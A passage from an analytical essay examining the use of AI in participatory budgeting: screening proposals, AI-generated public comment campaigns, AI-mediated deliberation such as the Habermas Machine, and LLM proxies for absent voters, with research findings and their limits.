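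More accurate predictions of votes would not protect minority ideas. If only 20 wheelchair users and their friends would vote for a gentler ramp, an accurate model will rank it low. Some counting rules can fund a cheap project that a small group strongly supports, but only if screening by predicted popularity hasn't already kept it off the ballot.

Zambrano and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They describe a "status-quo bias" and point out that a project the city has already built would score well even though it should not be listed again. They want predicted support to be only one factor, alongside fairness and diversity, in a first ranking that people then review. They also assume that tastes stay fairly stable from one round to the next, which they think is more plausible where stakes are low, as in their three cities. Their method would therefore be much less suitable for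 a dispute over closing a school.

The researchers did not test whether people could manipulate the software. If proposers learned that it favoured certain words, they could put those words in every title, and proposals might become more alike. People experienced in writing applications would probably learn this first.

The best argument for algorithmic shortlisting is that anyone can test a published procedure, whereas the volunteer committees that now choose projects may never write down their reasons. This is a good argument for publishing the criteria, but a committee could do that too.

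A city could sensibly use AI to decide which proposals staff examine first, as Zambrano and colleagues suggest. It could also send delegates a random sample of the ideas that the software ranked low. If delegates regularly found good proposals in that sample, the city would know that the screening was failing, which it would otherwise have no way to find out.

### Cheaper proposals and floods of comments

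AI can also help residents get their proposals past the screening. The proposal-writing system that Domingues and colleagues built could provide some of the help that New York's delegates needed from lawyers and experienced neighbours. It could help most with formal requirements, such as saying who owns the land. But it can't make an agency approve a kind of project that the agency has decided not to fund.

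Nobody seems to have shown yet that such help changes whose projects win. It might also spread a habit the New York organiser disliked, that of presenting wishes as eligible "needs". If an LLM can do this for any wish, skilled writers lose some of their advantage, but delegates will find it harder to tell which needs are real.

AI also makes writing a hundred proposals almost as easy as writing one. Public consultations have already faced something similar. In June 2025, the air quality regulator for much of Southern California was about to vote on fees for gas water heaters and furnaces to encourage a switch to electric ones. It received more than 20,000 comments against the plan, many of them written with AI, according to KFI AM 640's *Bill Handel* (2026). The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

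The comments came through CiviClick, a company that sells AI tools for political campaigns. According to Government Technology, CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people in the region from a database of supporters. By that account, AI helped real people express views they held.

The regulator's staff were suspicious and contacted about 175 of the senders. Only five replied, and three said they had not sent a comment, according to Planning Magazine. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were false, and the regulator never definitively established that AI wrote them. But even a few comments sent in people's names without their knowledge would be serious. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers asked the attorney general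 to investigate.

The vote was close, so the comments may have defeated the rules, but board members may have had other reasons for rejecting them. The available accounts don't show what would have happened without the campaign.

Participatory budgeting (PB) doesn't seem to have had a similar flood. It has some protection, because submitting an idea 500 times does not give anyone 500 votes. The danger comes before the vote, because if 10,000 ideas arrived instead of 1,100, delegates could not read them all and would have to rely more on software, or on whichever ideas they already knew about.

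Cities could limit how many ideas each person submits, or check that each idea came from a person. The Southern California regulator is considering requiring human verification. But strict identity checks could exclude undocumented immigrants who don't want to show papers, and New York's PB deliberately includes undocumented immigrants. A phone call about each shortlisted idea would exclude fewer people and would be manageable for a list of 50.

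### When officials use a chatbot to screen

In 2025 US officials used AI to screen public spending without a public vote. The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, had awarded grants to scholars, writers and research groups. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body created by President Trump, used ChatGPT to identify grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). In April the government cancelled more than $100 million in grants.

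Court findings confirm this use of the chatbot. On 7 May 2026, federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the grant cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them, according to PBS News' *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026). The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting of grants by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this argument, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument," as quoted in the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*.

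The case differs from participatory budgeting because officials were cancelling grants that the agency had already awarded, and residents had no part in choosing them. The main fault was legal. A more accurate chatbot would have found DEI-related grants more reliably, but the cancellations would still have been unconstitutional.

A PB programme could give officials similar power without anyone intending it. Cambridge requires projects to fit existing city policy. If staff asked an LLM which of 1,100 ideas conflicted with that policy, the answer would depend heavily on how they worded the question and how the model applied the word "conflict". A resident would have trouble finding out who had rejected their idea. In the Gustavo A. Madero case, by contrast, a resident could challenge the screening decision because a named public body had issued it on a known date. Cities that screen with AI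 could preserve that right by publishing the model's instructions and having a named official sign each rejection and give a reason that the resident can contest before the ballot closes.

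## Does discussion change what people want, and can AI host it?

Screening determines which projects reach the ballot, but residents may still change their minds before they vote. Someone who came to support the footbridge might choose the paving after hearing how long the south side has waited. That can only happen if people from the two sides talk, and participatory budgeting (PB) programmes vary widely in how much discussion they include.

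### From assemblies to online votes

Baiocchi's *Participation, Activism, and Politics* identifies neighbourhood discussion as the central feature of Porto Alegre's system. Other schemes worked through organised groups, for example by asking teachers about education policy. Baiocchi's *Emergent Public Spheres* describes assemblies in two of the city's poor districts, where participants regularly held open-ended, public-minded discussions. This is good evidence that these discussions took place, but not of how often they changed what people wanted.

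In New York and Cambridge, volunteer delegates do most of the talking. Cambridge's last cycle had about seven delegates for every 1,000 voters, and everyone else could vote without speaking to anyone. Online voting requires no contact between residents. However, *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes programmes that pair a large online vote with discussion forums, a combination that the researchers Hendriks and Michels call "participatory budgeting new style".

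### What discussion seems to change

Most of the evidence comes from citizens' assemblies, and it is mixed. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) notes that assemblies have brought opinions closer in some studies and driven them apart in others, and have led to both better and worse decisions.

*The Deliberative Deficit* uses surveys of 407 people from 12 citizens' assemblies on topics such as climate policy and urban planning. The average distance between two members' answers was about 6 per cent smaller after the assembly than before it, so most of their disagreement remained. Members usually hear from experts too, so these surveys can't show how much of the change came from discussion.

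The evidence from PB itself is thinner. People Powered's *Latest Research*, a digest of more than 70 articles and 34 case studies, says that participants may become more tolerant and more willing to resolve conflicts. But People Powered promotes PB, and tolerant people may be more likely to join. Su's account of the man who dropped his proposal after hearing about the tenants' laundry shows that discussion can change someone's priorities, but not how often it does. In the Kenyan trial, villages that held structured discussions did only slightly better than those that voted, a gap too small to show that discussion adds much to a binding vote.

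Discussion could also teach people what projects cost. Delegates learn this from city staff, but nobody seems to have measured how much other voters learn. An experiment on a different task suggests that sharing information may not be enough to change a decision. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 281 groups had to choose a city for an imaginary sporting event. Each member knew different facts, and a group could identify the best city only by combining them. An LLM leading the discussion got people to share more facts, mainly by drawing in the least active members. Yet neither the LLM nor a human facilitator had a significant effect on which city the groups chose.

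The best evidence that confident or powerful people dominate meetings is the Afghan trial, in which secret ballots reduced leaders' influence. Those villages had powerful headmen, so the effect may be weaker in a city, but the result is still a reason to end a discussion with a secret vote.

### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

Discussion can be useful even if nobody changes sides. The political scientists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer use the term meta-consensus for a shared understanding of how people's reasons lead to their choices. People who have it may still disagree sharply about what to do, but they share an understanding of the reasons for their disagreement.

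Suppose the north side at first thinks the south side doesn't care about children, and the south side thinks the north side just wants a pleasant walk. After an evening's discussion, both accept that children cross the stream on wet stones, that the south side's street has waited eight years for repairs, and that the choice depends on whether the danger matters more than the wait. The vote may split just as it would have before, but residents now know what they are voting about and what might change people's minds. If the school started a bus service for the north side, for example, both sides would see that the case for the bridge had weakened.

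Conversely, everyone might sign a statement that the town should be "safe and fair for all" without understanding one another any better.

Researchers measure meta-consensus with the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate 20 to 40 statements about an issue and rank the possible policies, both before and after discussing it. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how closely their ratings match and how closely their rankings match, each on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). They then take the gap between the two numbers.

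If two residents score 0.8 on reasons and −0.4 on projects, the gap is 1.2. They see the issue in much the same way but want different things, so their reasons don't fully explain their disagreement. If they score −0.4 on both, the gap is zero, because they disagree about projects as much as they do about reasons. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap, so a perfectly consistent group scores 1. In the 12 assemblies the index rose by about 0.10, which means the average gap shrank by only about 0.05.

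Google DeepMind researchers Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) use "meta-consensus" differently in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* They apply it to people who accept an outcome because the process was fair. A resident could do that without understanding the other side.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine is the best-known attempt to have AI lead a discussion. In the main experiments, groups of about five people spent roughly 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

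1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. An LLM uses these opinions to draft many possible group statements.
3. A second LLM predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the leading drafts.
5. Members rank these drafts themselves, then privately criticise the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to write and select revised statements. Members rank these too, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

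The fourth step is a simulated election, with a voting rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Otherwise, five similar drafts in favour of the footbridge could divide its supporters and let a less popular draft win. The rule also uses rankings instead of scores for strength of feeling, which makes it harder to gain influence by exaggerating. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements people endorsed.

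Members deal privately with the mediator and never speak to one another, an arrangement mediators call a caucus. It protects shy people from social pressure, but Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it also removes the chance to build trust. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects that the design reduces people to producing and rating opinions.

### What the Habermas Machine achieved

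The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent.

The AI's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' 105, but people still endorsed the AI's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Another 155 people who took no part in the discussions found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at expressing the majority's view. They saw no difference in whether the statements included the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs and had no chance to revise their statements after criticism, so professionals might have done better.

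The researchers measured agreement by taking the percentage of a group on one side of a question and subtracting the percentage on the other, so a group that split four to one would score 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Even so, participants said their view had not changed in 60 per cent of discussions.

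In another 75 groups, people read and rated one another's opinions but received no group statement. They stayed as divided as before, so seeing other opinions was not enough to bring them together. Groups also moved closer together in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that the procedure may matter more than whether AI runs it.

People tended to move towards the majority, but only modestly. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. Yet members' criticism gave the minority more influence over the text. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. In a budget dispute, the south side might gain space in the statement and still lose supporters for its paving.

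The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of the nine issues. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while opinion on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth, the question most like a spending request, rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but that could have been chance. The participants had no expert evidence and no fixed budget to divide.

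The assembly confirmed the main results with a new sample, but the same team ran it. No independent team seems to have repeated the whole experiment.

Critics mostly dispute what the results mean. *The Deliberative Deficit* calls them underdetermined, because people may have thought through one another's reasons, or the system may have found wording that all of them could accept. The fall in division shows that some people changed their stated positions, but not why. Measuring the Deliberative Reason Index before and after would help settle this. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raise another possibility in a letter to *Science*. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* (2025), people may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as its ranking method. If they think an algorithm must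 be neutral, their approval is weaker evidence that a statement is fair.

### A test on dividing money

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI in live discussions about how to divide money. The 879 participants were in groups of three. Each person first worked alone to divide a sum among three charities. The group then discussed the choice by text for five minutes, and each person divided the sum again. The results determined how the researchers gave away $7,200 in real money, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence.

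In the larger of two studies, each of 225 groups held one discussion without AI and two with it. One AI mainly summarised what people had said, and the other stepped in when it detected a problem, such as people agreeing before giving reasons. Neither significantly increased agreement, but there was little room for an increase because groups typically scored about 91 out of 100 for agreement after their first discussion.

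The AI did affect where some of the money went. The charity with the clearest change was the Global Fund for Women.

| Discussion | Messages written by people | Inequality in messages between members | Global Fund for Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15.0 | 2.22 | – |
| AI that summarised | 14.0 | 2.39 | 3.8 points lower |
| AI that stepped in | 14.0 | 2.14 | 5.5 points lower |

The transcripts suggest this happened because, when one person proposed an unusual division, the AI often repeated it in a summary, which made it look like a serious starting point. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance and looked at only nine charities, so the exact figures need confirming. But the mechanism is plausible, and few participants would notice it. In a town with $300,000 left, a shift of 5.5 percentage points would move $16,500.

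Most participants preferred having the AI, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. Message counts don't support this, because people wrote slightly fewer messages and participation was about as unequal as before. People may still have felt that others paid more attention to what they said, which message counts can't measure. A city should therefore not rely on a satisfaction survey to tell whether AI has given quiet residents more influence.

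These participants had tried the AI. The 1,850 Germans surveyed in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) were reluctant to join AI-run discussions, but they had only read descriptions of them. Experience might make people less reluctant, though differences between the two groups could also explain the contrast.

Lazar and Manuali's objection applies here too, because the participants' own interests were not at stake and the rules rewarded them for agreeing. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones might steer groups less, or steer them more persuasively.

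### Will the statement say who pays?

In the town with $300,000, both sides could sign a statement that children should get to school safely and every neighbourhood should have its turn, but they still wouldn't have decided how to spend the money. The hard part of a contested budget is deciding who goes without. Because that decision divides people, a system that looks for agreement may leave it out.

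*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, reports that people with opposing views agree more easily on "anodyne or abstract" statements than on specific ones. Methods that look only for agreement therefore tend to favour vague wording. Tessler and colleagues accept that the Habermas Machine might produce "short, bland statements" for large groups, although its statements for small groups were informative.

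They reply that a group can find common ground without agreeing on an answer. A statement could record where the group agrees and disagrees, to prepare for a vote or a negotiation. For the town, it might record that both projects are needed and neither should wait more than two years, but that residents disagree about which should come first. That would give voters a clear choice and rule out ignoring either side. Members can also use the round of criticism to ask who pays.

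This reply shows that such a system could be specific, but not that it will be. The researchers trained the Habermas Machine to write statements that people endorse, and a statement that names the losing street will usually lose some endorsements. A city could require every draft to list projects that fit the budget and say what would go unfunded, though nobody seems to have tested this. Fewer people would sign, but their signatures would mean more because they would know what was being given up.

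Asking AI for a compromise instead of a consensus may help, because a compromise requires each side to give something up. *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026) trained models to write compromises between people with positive and negative views of a place. A good compromise had to consider both sides' suggestions and show equal empathy for both. But a statement could meet that standard and still not fund the paving of the south side's street.

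Another approach is to let people change the budget as they talk. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a tool used in Kultur Komitee, a programme in which citizens award grants. Groups could adjust project budgets during their discussion, with the Method of Equal Shares as the starting point. This keeps the cost of each choice visible, whereas a written statement can leave it out.

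In large groups, it is also hard to check whether one statement reflects everyone's opinions. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everyone. Residents could inspect the statements at every level and see where a point disappeared. But with each extra level, a specific point such as "the south side has waited eight years" could be reduced to "fairness matters". The published experiments tested groups of no more than about five people.

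### Discussions between AI models

Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) gives people's limited attention as a reason to let AI representatives deliberate for them.

*The Deliberative Deficit* gives reasons for caution. It reports 1,980 test runs in which groups of five AI agents, using models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, discussed the topics of the 12 citizens' assemblies. The agents were about as respectful and as good at giving reasons as people. But their initial views were only about a third as varied as people's, and discussion did not bring them closer together. Even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their score on the Deliberative Reason Index rose by only 0.03, compared with 0.10 for people. They did best on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and their scores fell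 on more ethically contested topics, such as begging in Uppsala, Sweden.

A small follow-up gave the agents different values, based on real assembly members' answers. This made their starting views more varied than people's, but their index scores still did not improve. In the human assemblies, discussion made people's choices converge more than their reasons, whereas the AI agents' reasons converged while their choices stayed as far apart as before.

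## Who is missing from the vote, and can AI stand in for them?

Most residents take no part in participatory budgeting (PB). *Who is Interested in Participating in Participatory Budgeting?* (Doherty, Pavel and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that an average of less than 2 per cent of eligible New Yorkers voted on PB projects over six years, and that 1 to 3 per cent of people took part in Spain. Cambridge's turnout of about one in ten is high by comparison.

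Low turnout raises two issues that people often confuse. One is whether voters resemble the population in age, income and other respects, and the other is turnout bias, the difference between what voters choose and what the whole population would choose. Voters in the town with $300,000 left could be much older than their neighbours and still want the same projects. They could also match the town in age, income and race but come mostly from families whose children cross the stream, and so choose different projects than the whole town would.

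### Who votes

In New York's first year of PB, people of colour and people on low incomes took part at higher rates than in ordinary elections, according to the Urban Justice Center's *PBNYC Data Summary* (2012). The Center's *A People's Budget* covers a later year, when the number of participants tripled to more than 50,000. It found that nearly 60 per cent of voters identified as people of colour, 30 per cent had household incomes of $25,000 or less, and nearly a quarter reported some barrier to voting in regular elections. Its key findings appear on the website of OIDP, an international network for participatory democracy.

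Doherty and colleagues cite less encouraging studies, in which non-white New Yorkers were no better represented in PB than in elections, and Black and Hispanic residents were underrepresented among PB voters in Chicago. The findings may differ because surveys reach only voters who agree to answer, and because the districts that adopt PB do not mirror the whole city. For example, if 30 per cent of voters are poor, poor residents are overrepresented in a district where they make up 20 per cent of the population, but underrepresented in one where they make up half.

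Surveys like these usually can't show whether poor voters chose different projects from rich ones. Somerville, Massachusetts, offered voters an optional survey after they voted but deliberately did not link the answers to ballots, according to the city's *Participatory Budgeting Voter Demographics* (2023). This protects the secret ballot but makes turnout bias very hard to measure.

### Do different voters choose different projects?

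The best evidence comes from a 2014 vote in Rio Grande do Sul, the Brazilian state whose capital is Porto Alegre. About 1.3 million people voted, 15.2 per cent of those old enough to vote, which made it the largest PB vote in the world. Each of the state's 28 regions had its own ballot, and voters could choose up to four projects from a list of 10 to 20. In *Does Online Voting Change the Outcome?*, Mellon, Peixoto and Sjoberg (2017) compared the choices of about 256,000 people who voted online with those of nearly 1.1 million who voted in person.

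Online voters were more likely than offline voters to be men, to be under 30 and to have a degree. Other things being equal, someone with a postgraduate degree was 39 percentage points more likely to vote online than someone with no formal education.

Yet online and in-person voters chose almost the same projects. Across 440 projects, a project's share of the in-person vote explained 84 per cent of the variation in its share of the online vote. Online voters gave basic education and health projects about one percentage point more of the vote than the in-person results predicted, but these differences were no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for whether a project was redistributive. Although online voters were better off, they were not significantly less likely to support the 44 projects that clearly aimed at redistribution, such as low-income housing.

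Mellon and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that voters knew little about the projects and had no party labels to guide them. Projects did better if they appeared near the top of the ballot or had longer descriptions. Moving a project from first place to twentieth lowered its support by about 1.5 percentage points. Few projects were ideological, and public meetings had already settled the list of options, perhaps leaving out the most divisive ones. The researchers think larger differences are plausible in elections where voters have more information and parties signal which side to take.

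This makes the result less reassuring for contested spending. Two groups that know little may choose alike because the same ballot influences both, and they might disagree once they learned who would gain and who would pay.

The study also compares two groups of voters, so it does not show what the other 85 per cent of adults wanted. In a phone survey, 78 per cent of non-voters said they did not know about the process. The nearest thing to evidence about non-voters' choices comes from the online voters. Of these, 69 per cent said they would not have voted without the online option, yet the online vote closely matched the in-person one.

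A separate automated phone survey on the day of the vote asked people about their backgrounds.

| Share of each group in Rio Grande do Sul | Non-voters | In-person voters | Online voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 29 | 33% | 25% | 28% |
| Women | 50% | 56% | 47% |
| University degree | 18% | 14% | 25% |
| Income of 1,500 reais or more | 33% | 25% | 46% |
| Use the internet daily | 50% | 43% | 67% |

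Non-voters were the youngest group, but on the other measures they fell between the two groups of voters, so their backgrounds give little reason to expect that they would have chosen very differently. However, only about 2 per cent of the people called completed the survey, and the published results do not include which projects non-voters preferred.

Doherty and colleagues came closer to asking that question. They surveyed 1,446 residents of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, through opt-in online panels. People with more education and higher incomes were more interested in taking part in PB. After the researchers accounted for such differences, Black and Latino residents were more interested than white residents in most stages of the process. People who thought their neighbourhood was already in good condition were also more interested, although the researchers had expected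 the opposite.

The survey then asked how people would spend $1 million on public spaces in their community. Streets and traffic came up most often, followed by parks, lighting and sidewalks. Interested and uninterested people gave similar answers. The one clear difference was that 43 per cent of the least interested quarter mentioned streets and traffic, compared with 33 per cent of the most interested quarter.

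Stated interest is a loose guide to behaviour, since 73 per cent said they were somewhat or very interested in voting, many times the usual turnout. The survey also recorded only broad kinds of project. As Doherty and colleagues point out, two people who both want sidewalk repairs may not agree on which sidewalk, and in a contested budget the location may be all that is in dispute. Neither study can rule out that low turnout badly distorts a choice between the north side and the south side, even if it does little to distort a choice between streets and parks.

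### PB voters and ordinary elections

Turnout also matters because taking part in PB may make people more likely to vote in other elections. *Testing the Participation Hypothesis* (2023) linked New York's PB participants to state voting records and found that taking part made them 8.4 percentage points more likely to vote in ordinary elections. The effect was larger among groups that often vote less, including young people, Black voters and people with lower incomes or less education. *Towards a PB+* (Su, 2026) lists higher turnout in later elections as one sign of PB's democratic potential.

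The researchers compared PB voters with similar people in council districts without PB. They used coarsened exact matching, which sorts people into groups by broad characteristics, such as age band, and compares people only within each group. This is much better than comparing PB voters with everyone else, who may vote less for many reasons unrelated to PB.

It can't remove every difference. PB voters chose to take part, while many people in the other districts would not have voted even if they'd had the chance. If PB attracts people who are already becoming more interested in politics, the true effect is smaller than 8.4 points. Any real effect would be a reason to prefer getting people to vote over predicting their votes, because people whose votes are only predicted don't experience taking part.

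### How to build an AI proxy

The simplest AI proxy uses only demographics. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* gives an example prompt that tells the model to imagine it is a young, left-wing Brazilian man with a degree who lives in urban Rio de Janeiro. The model then chooses between two policies. Developers can improve its predictions by training it further on real people's choices, which is called fine-tuning.

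A richer proxy uses answers from a survey or interview, such as whether a person cares more about parks or buses. Another uses the person's past votes to predict the next one. When Gudiño-Rosero added people's earlier choices to their demographics, the predictions more accurately reflected what the whole group wanted. Proxies are hardest to build for the people who most need them, those who have never voted in PB, because they have no past votes to learn from and may be the least likely to answer a survey.

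### Predicting choices in Brazil

Gudiño-Rosero's data came from 267 volunteers who used a website during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six LLMs on data from half of the volunteers and used them to predict the other half's choices from their demographics. The best model was right 76.7 per cent of the time and three others about 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

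The models had learned more than party loyalty. They were still right 65 to 77 per cent of the time when both policies came from the same candidate's programme and a person's politics alone could not predict their choice. This matters for PB because its projects have no party labels.

But all six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than people without degrees, even when the researchers trained them on equal numbers from each group. If a city used such proxies to make up for low turnout among less educated residents, it would be relying on the models' less accurate predictions. The models also sometimes changed their answer when the same two policies appeared in the opposite order.

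The results were better for the group as a whole. The researchers took a random 5 per cent of the volunteers, about 13 people, and used their choices to estimate how popular each policy was among all 267. The sample alone explained about 30 per cent of the variation in popularity. Adding predictions for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75 per cent. With a sample of 25 per cent, adding predictions raised the figure by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

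This is the strongest result in favour of proxies, but it started from a random sample. PB voters choose to take part, so a model trained on their votes could wrongly predict that non-voters in each group share the voters' preferences. The result also comes from 267 volunteers, and the researchers do not claim that these volunteers represent Brazil.

Today's models are far more capable than those in the study, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and would probably do better. Still, no model can distinguish two people who have the same description. If two graduates of the same age live on the same street and one uses a wheelchair, a proxy based only on age, education and street will predict that they have the same view of a proposed ramp.

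### Proxies in a real participatory budget

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) tested AI proxies on a 2023 participatory budgeting vote in Aarau, Switzerland. Each of the 1,703 voters had 10 points to distribute among at least three of 33 projects. The researchers built proxies for 505 voters who had also answered a survey about their backgrounds, their politics, the kinds of project they wanted and the people they wanted to help.

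On average, the proxies matched 5.7 per cent of a voter's preferences between pairs of projects. That is far too low to treat a proxy's ballot as the person's own, although random guesses would also score low with so many projects. The match was 28 per cent in a hypothetical vote on five projects and 84.5 per cent in US elections with two options. Success in predicting elections is therefore weak evidence that proxies can predict PB ballots.

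The winning projects matched much better, at about 70 per cent under two proportional counting rules, including the Method of Equal Shares, but considerably less under a greedy rule. Some errors in individual ballots probably cancelled out, but the counting rule also helped. Equal Shares funds many inexpensive projects that need few supporters, so its results tend to be stable. When the researchers removed 80 per cent of the voters, 84 per cent of the winners stayed the same. A similar list of winners is therefore weak evidence that the proxies understood the voters.

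Zambrano and colleagues also note that LLMs predict total votes more reliably than individual ballots. This is a problem for any city that wants to combine proxies with Equal Shares, because the rule depends on which voters support which projects.

Majumdar and colleagues also asked whether AI proxies could make up for people who stay away. They had no data on real abstainers, so they used 252 people who had voted and had completed surveys before and after the vote. From these, they picked out people who seemed likely to abstain, based on little interest in politics, weak digital skills or low trust in institutions. They removed these people's ballots, replaced some with proxies, and measured how far this restored the original winners. Proxies restored more of the original result when the missing voters came from these groups than when they were chosen at random, and up to 50 per cent more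 for the least engaged group.

The test shows that proxies can partly repair a result after some voters disappear, but not that they can represent people who really stayed away, because everyone in it had cared enough to vote and complete two surveys. The proxies also relied heavily on people's stated preferences about kinds of project. Removing these reduced accuracy more than removing any other information. An ordinary statistical model with the same data did slightly better than the LLMs, which suggests that much of the useful information was in the survey answers.

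The errors were also uneven, so they would not all cancel out. Proxies tended to match voters who supported projects for families or the environment, and to be wrong about those who supported projects for elderly people.

### When a proxy has to give reasons

A proxy that takes part in a consultation or discussion also has to argue for its choices. *DOCKET*, a benchmark from November 2026, compared comments written by AI models with comments written by people on 558 sets of proposed US regulations. Only 18 to 33 per cent of the models' claims matched a claim that a person had made about the same regulations.

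The models also relied on different kinds of argument. The table compares claims by GPT-5 mini with claims by people.

| Share of claims | GPT-5 mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural, such as objections to timing or process | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| About values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| From personal experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Opposed to the proposal | 5.1% | 30.4% |

In a dispute over the footbridge, comments like these might include requests for a clearer timetable and a review after two years. They would be much less likely to include the objection that the bridge is wrong for the town, or a report that a child fell on the wet stones last winter. Statements like those make spending contested, and other residents can't respond to them if nobody makes them.

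The researchers gave models the role of a particular group, such as a labour union or an advocacy organisation. Models in these roles covered more of the points people had made, mainly because most of them wrote three to six times as many claims. But the share of their claims that matched one a person had made rose by no more than about two percentage points. Most of the models agreed least with labour unions, and telling them to argue like a union did not close the gap. Human commenters outside the unions also agreed with unions less than with other groups, but the models agreed with unions even less.

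*DOCKET* tested models older than today's best, and federal regulations are more technical than a list of local projects. Interviews with real residents would also give a proxy more information than a role does. But a proxy built from age and neighbourhood would have no personal experience to report, so any that a better model supplied would be invented.

### Outreach, weighting and random samples

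Before predicting what absent residents want, a city can try to reach them. Peixoto, Sjoberg and Mellon's *A Get Out The Vote (GOTV) Experiment* describes a randomised trial in Rio Grande do Sul in 2014 with 43,384 people who had voted online before. Emails and a text message raised online turnout by 4.7 percentage points, from 22.6 per cent. Plain information about the vote worked better than reminding people that they could win extra tickets for a prize draw.

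The trial found no sign that the extra voters chose differently, but it could reliably detect only very large gaps, of about 19 percentage points or more. It also did not include people who had never voted. They might be harder to persuade, but 78 per cent of non-voters did not know about the process, so telling them about it could do a lot to raise turnout.

The method of outreach affects who votes. *Effects of the Internet on Participation* (Spada, Mellon and colleagues, 2015) reports that online voting raised total turnout in Rio Grande do Sul by 8.2 per cent, but mainly attracted younger, richer and better educated people, and more men than women. In New York's citywide programme, The People's Money, 122,380 of the 134,418 people who voted in 2026 did so in person on paper (New York City Civic Engagement Commission, *3.2 Winning Ideas*, 2026). Local organisations hosted ballot boxes,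 canvassed neighbourhoods and ran events.

Even that effort reached the equivalent of about 2 per cent of the city's adults. La Follette School's *Chicago's participatory budgeting a positive, but incomplete, step toward inclusion* describes several years of fieldwork in the Rogers Park neighbourhood, where the researcher Denia Garcia found that street outreach only partly succeeded in including marginalised groups. Outreach is therefore unlikely to remove turnout bias on its own, but the votes it adds are cast by real people.

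A city could instead weight the votes it receives. If tenants were half of the population but a quarter of voters, each tenant's ballot would count for more, as in an opinion poll. This assumes that tenants who vote want the same things as tenants who don't. An AI proxy built from demographic data makes much the same assumption, but the assumption is easier to see in a published weight than in a model's predictions.

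Weighting requires the city to know which group each ballot came from. Officials in the Brazilian trial learned this without identifying anyone by attaching only a group label to each vote and removing the voter's identity before decrypting the choice. Many residents would still object to votes that count unequally. A city could avoid this objection by publishing the weighted result only for comparison and letting the ordinary count decide the winners. No study seems to have tested weighting in PB.

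Asking a random sample of residents avoids both predictions and unequal votes. If 500 randomly chosen people filled in the ballot, the city could usually estimate support for each project to within four or five percentage points, however large its population. In the Brazilian experiment, proxies helped most with a sample of about 13 people, and few cities would need to rely on a sample that small. But some people won't answer, and they may differ from those who do.

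Aarau's experience suggests that a survey can reach many people who don't vote. The city sent letters inviting all citizens to take a survey before the PB vote, and 3,592 responded, more than twice the number who later voted. Majumdar and colleagues used some of these answers to build proxies, but a city could also publish what such respondents want and compare it with the ballot result.

### A predicted vote is not consent

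People may skip a PB vote because they never heard of it, could not get to it, don't mind which project wins, or refuse to endorse a process they distrust. An AI proxy would record support for particular projects in every case. For example, someone who abstained to protest how small the fund was could be counted as supporting new benches. Majumdar and colleagues recognise this problem and do not advocate replacing people who choose to abstain. They intend proxies for people who want to take part but face barriers.

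Supporters of proxies can reply that silence is not consent either. The city will spend the money whether or not a night-shift worker votes, and ignoring the worker's probable wishes is no more respectful than estimating them. This is a good reason to collect evidence about absent residents, but it does not show that the evidence should count as their votes, because a city can consider an estimate without claiming that anyone authorised it.

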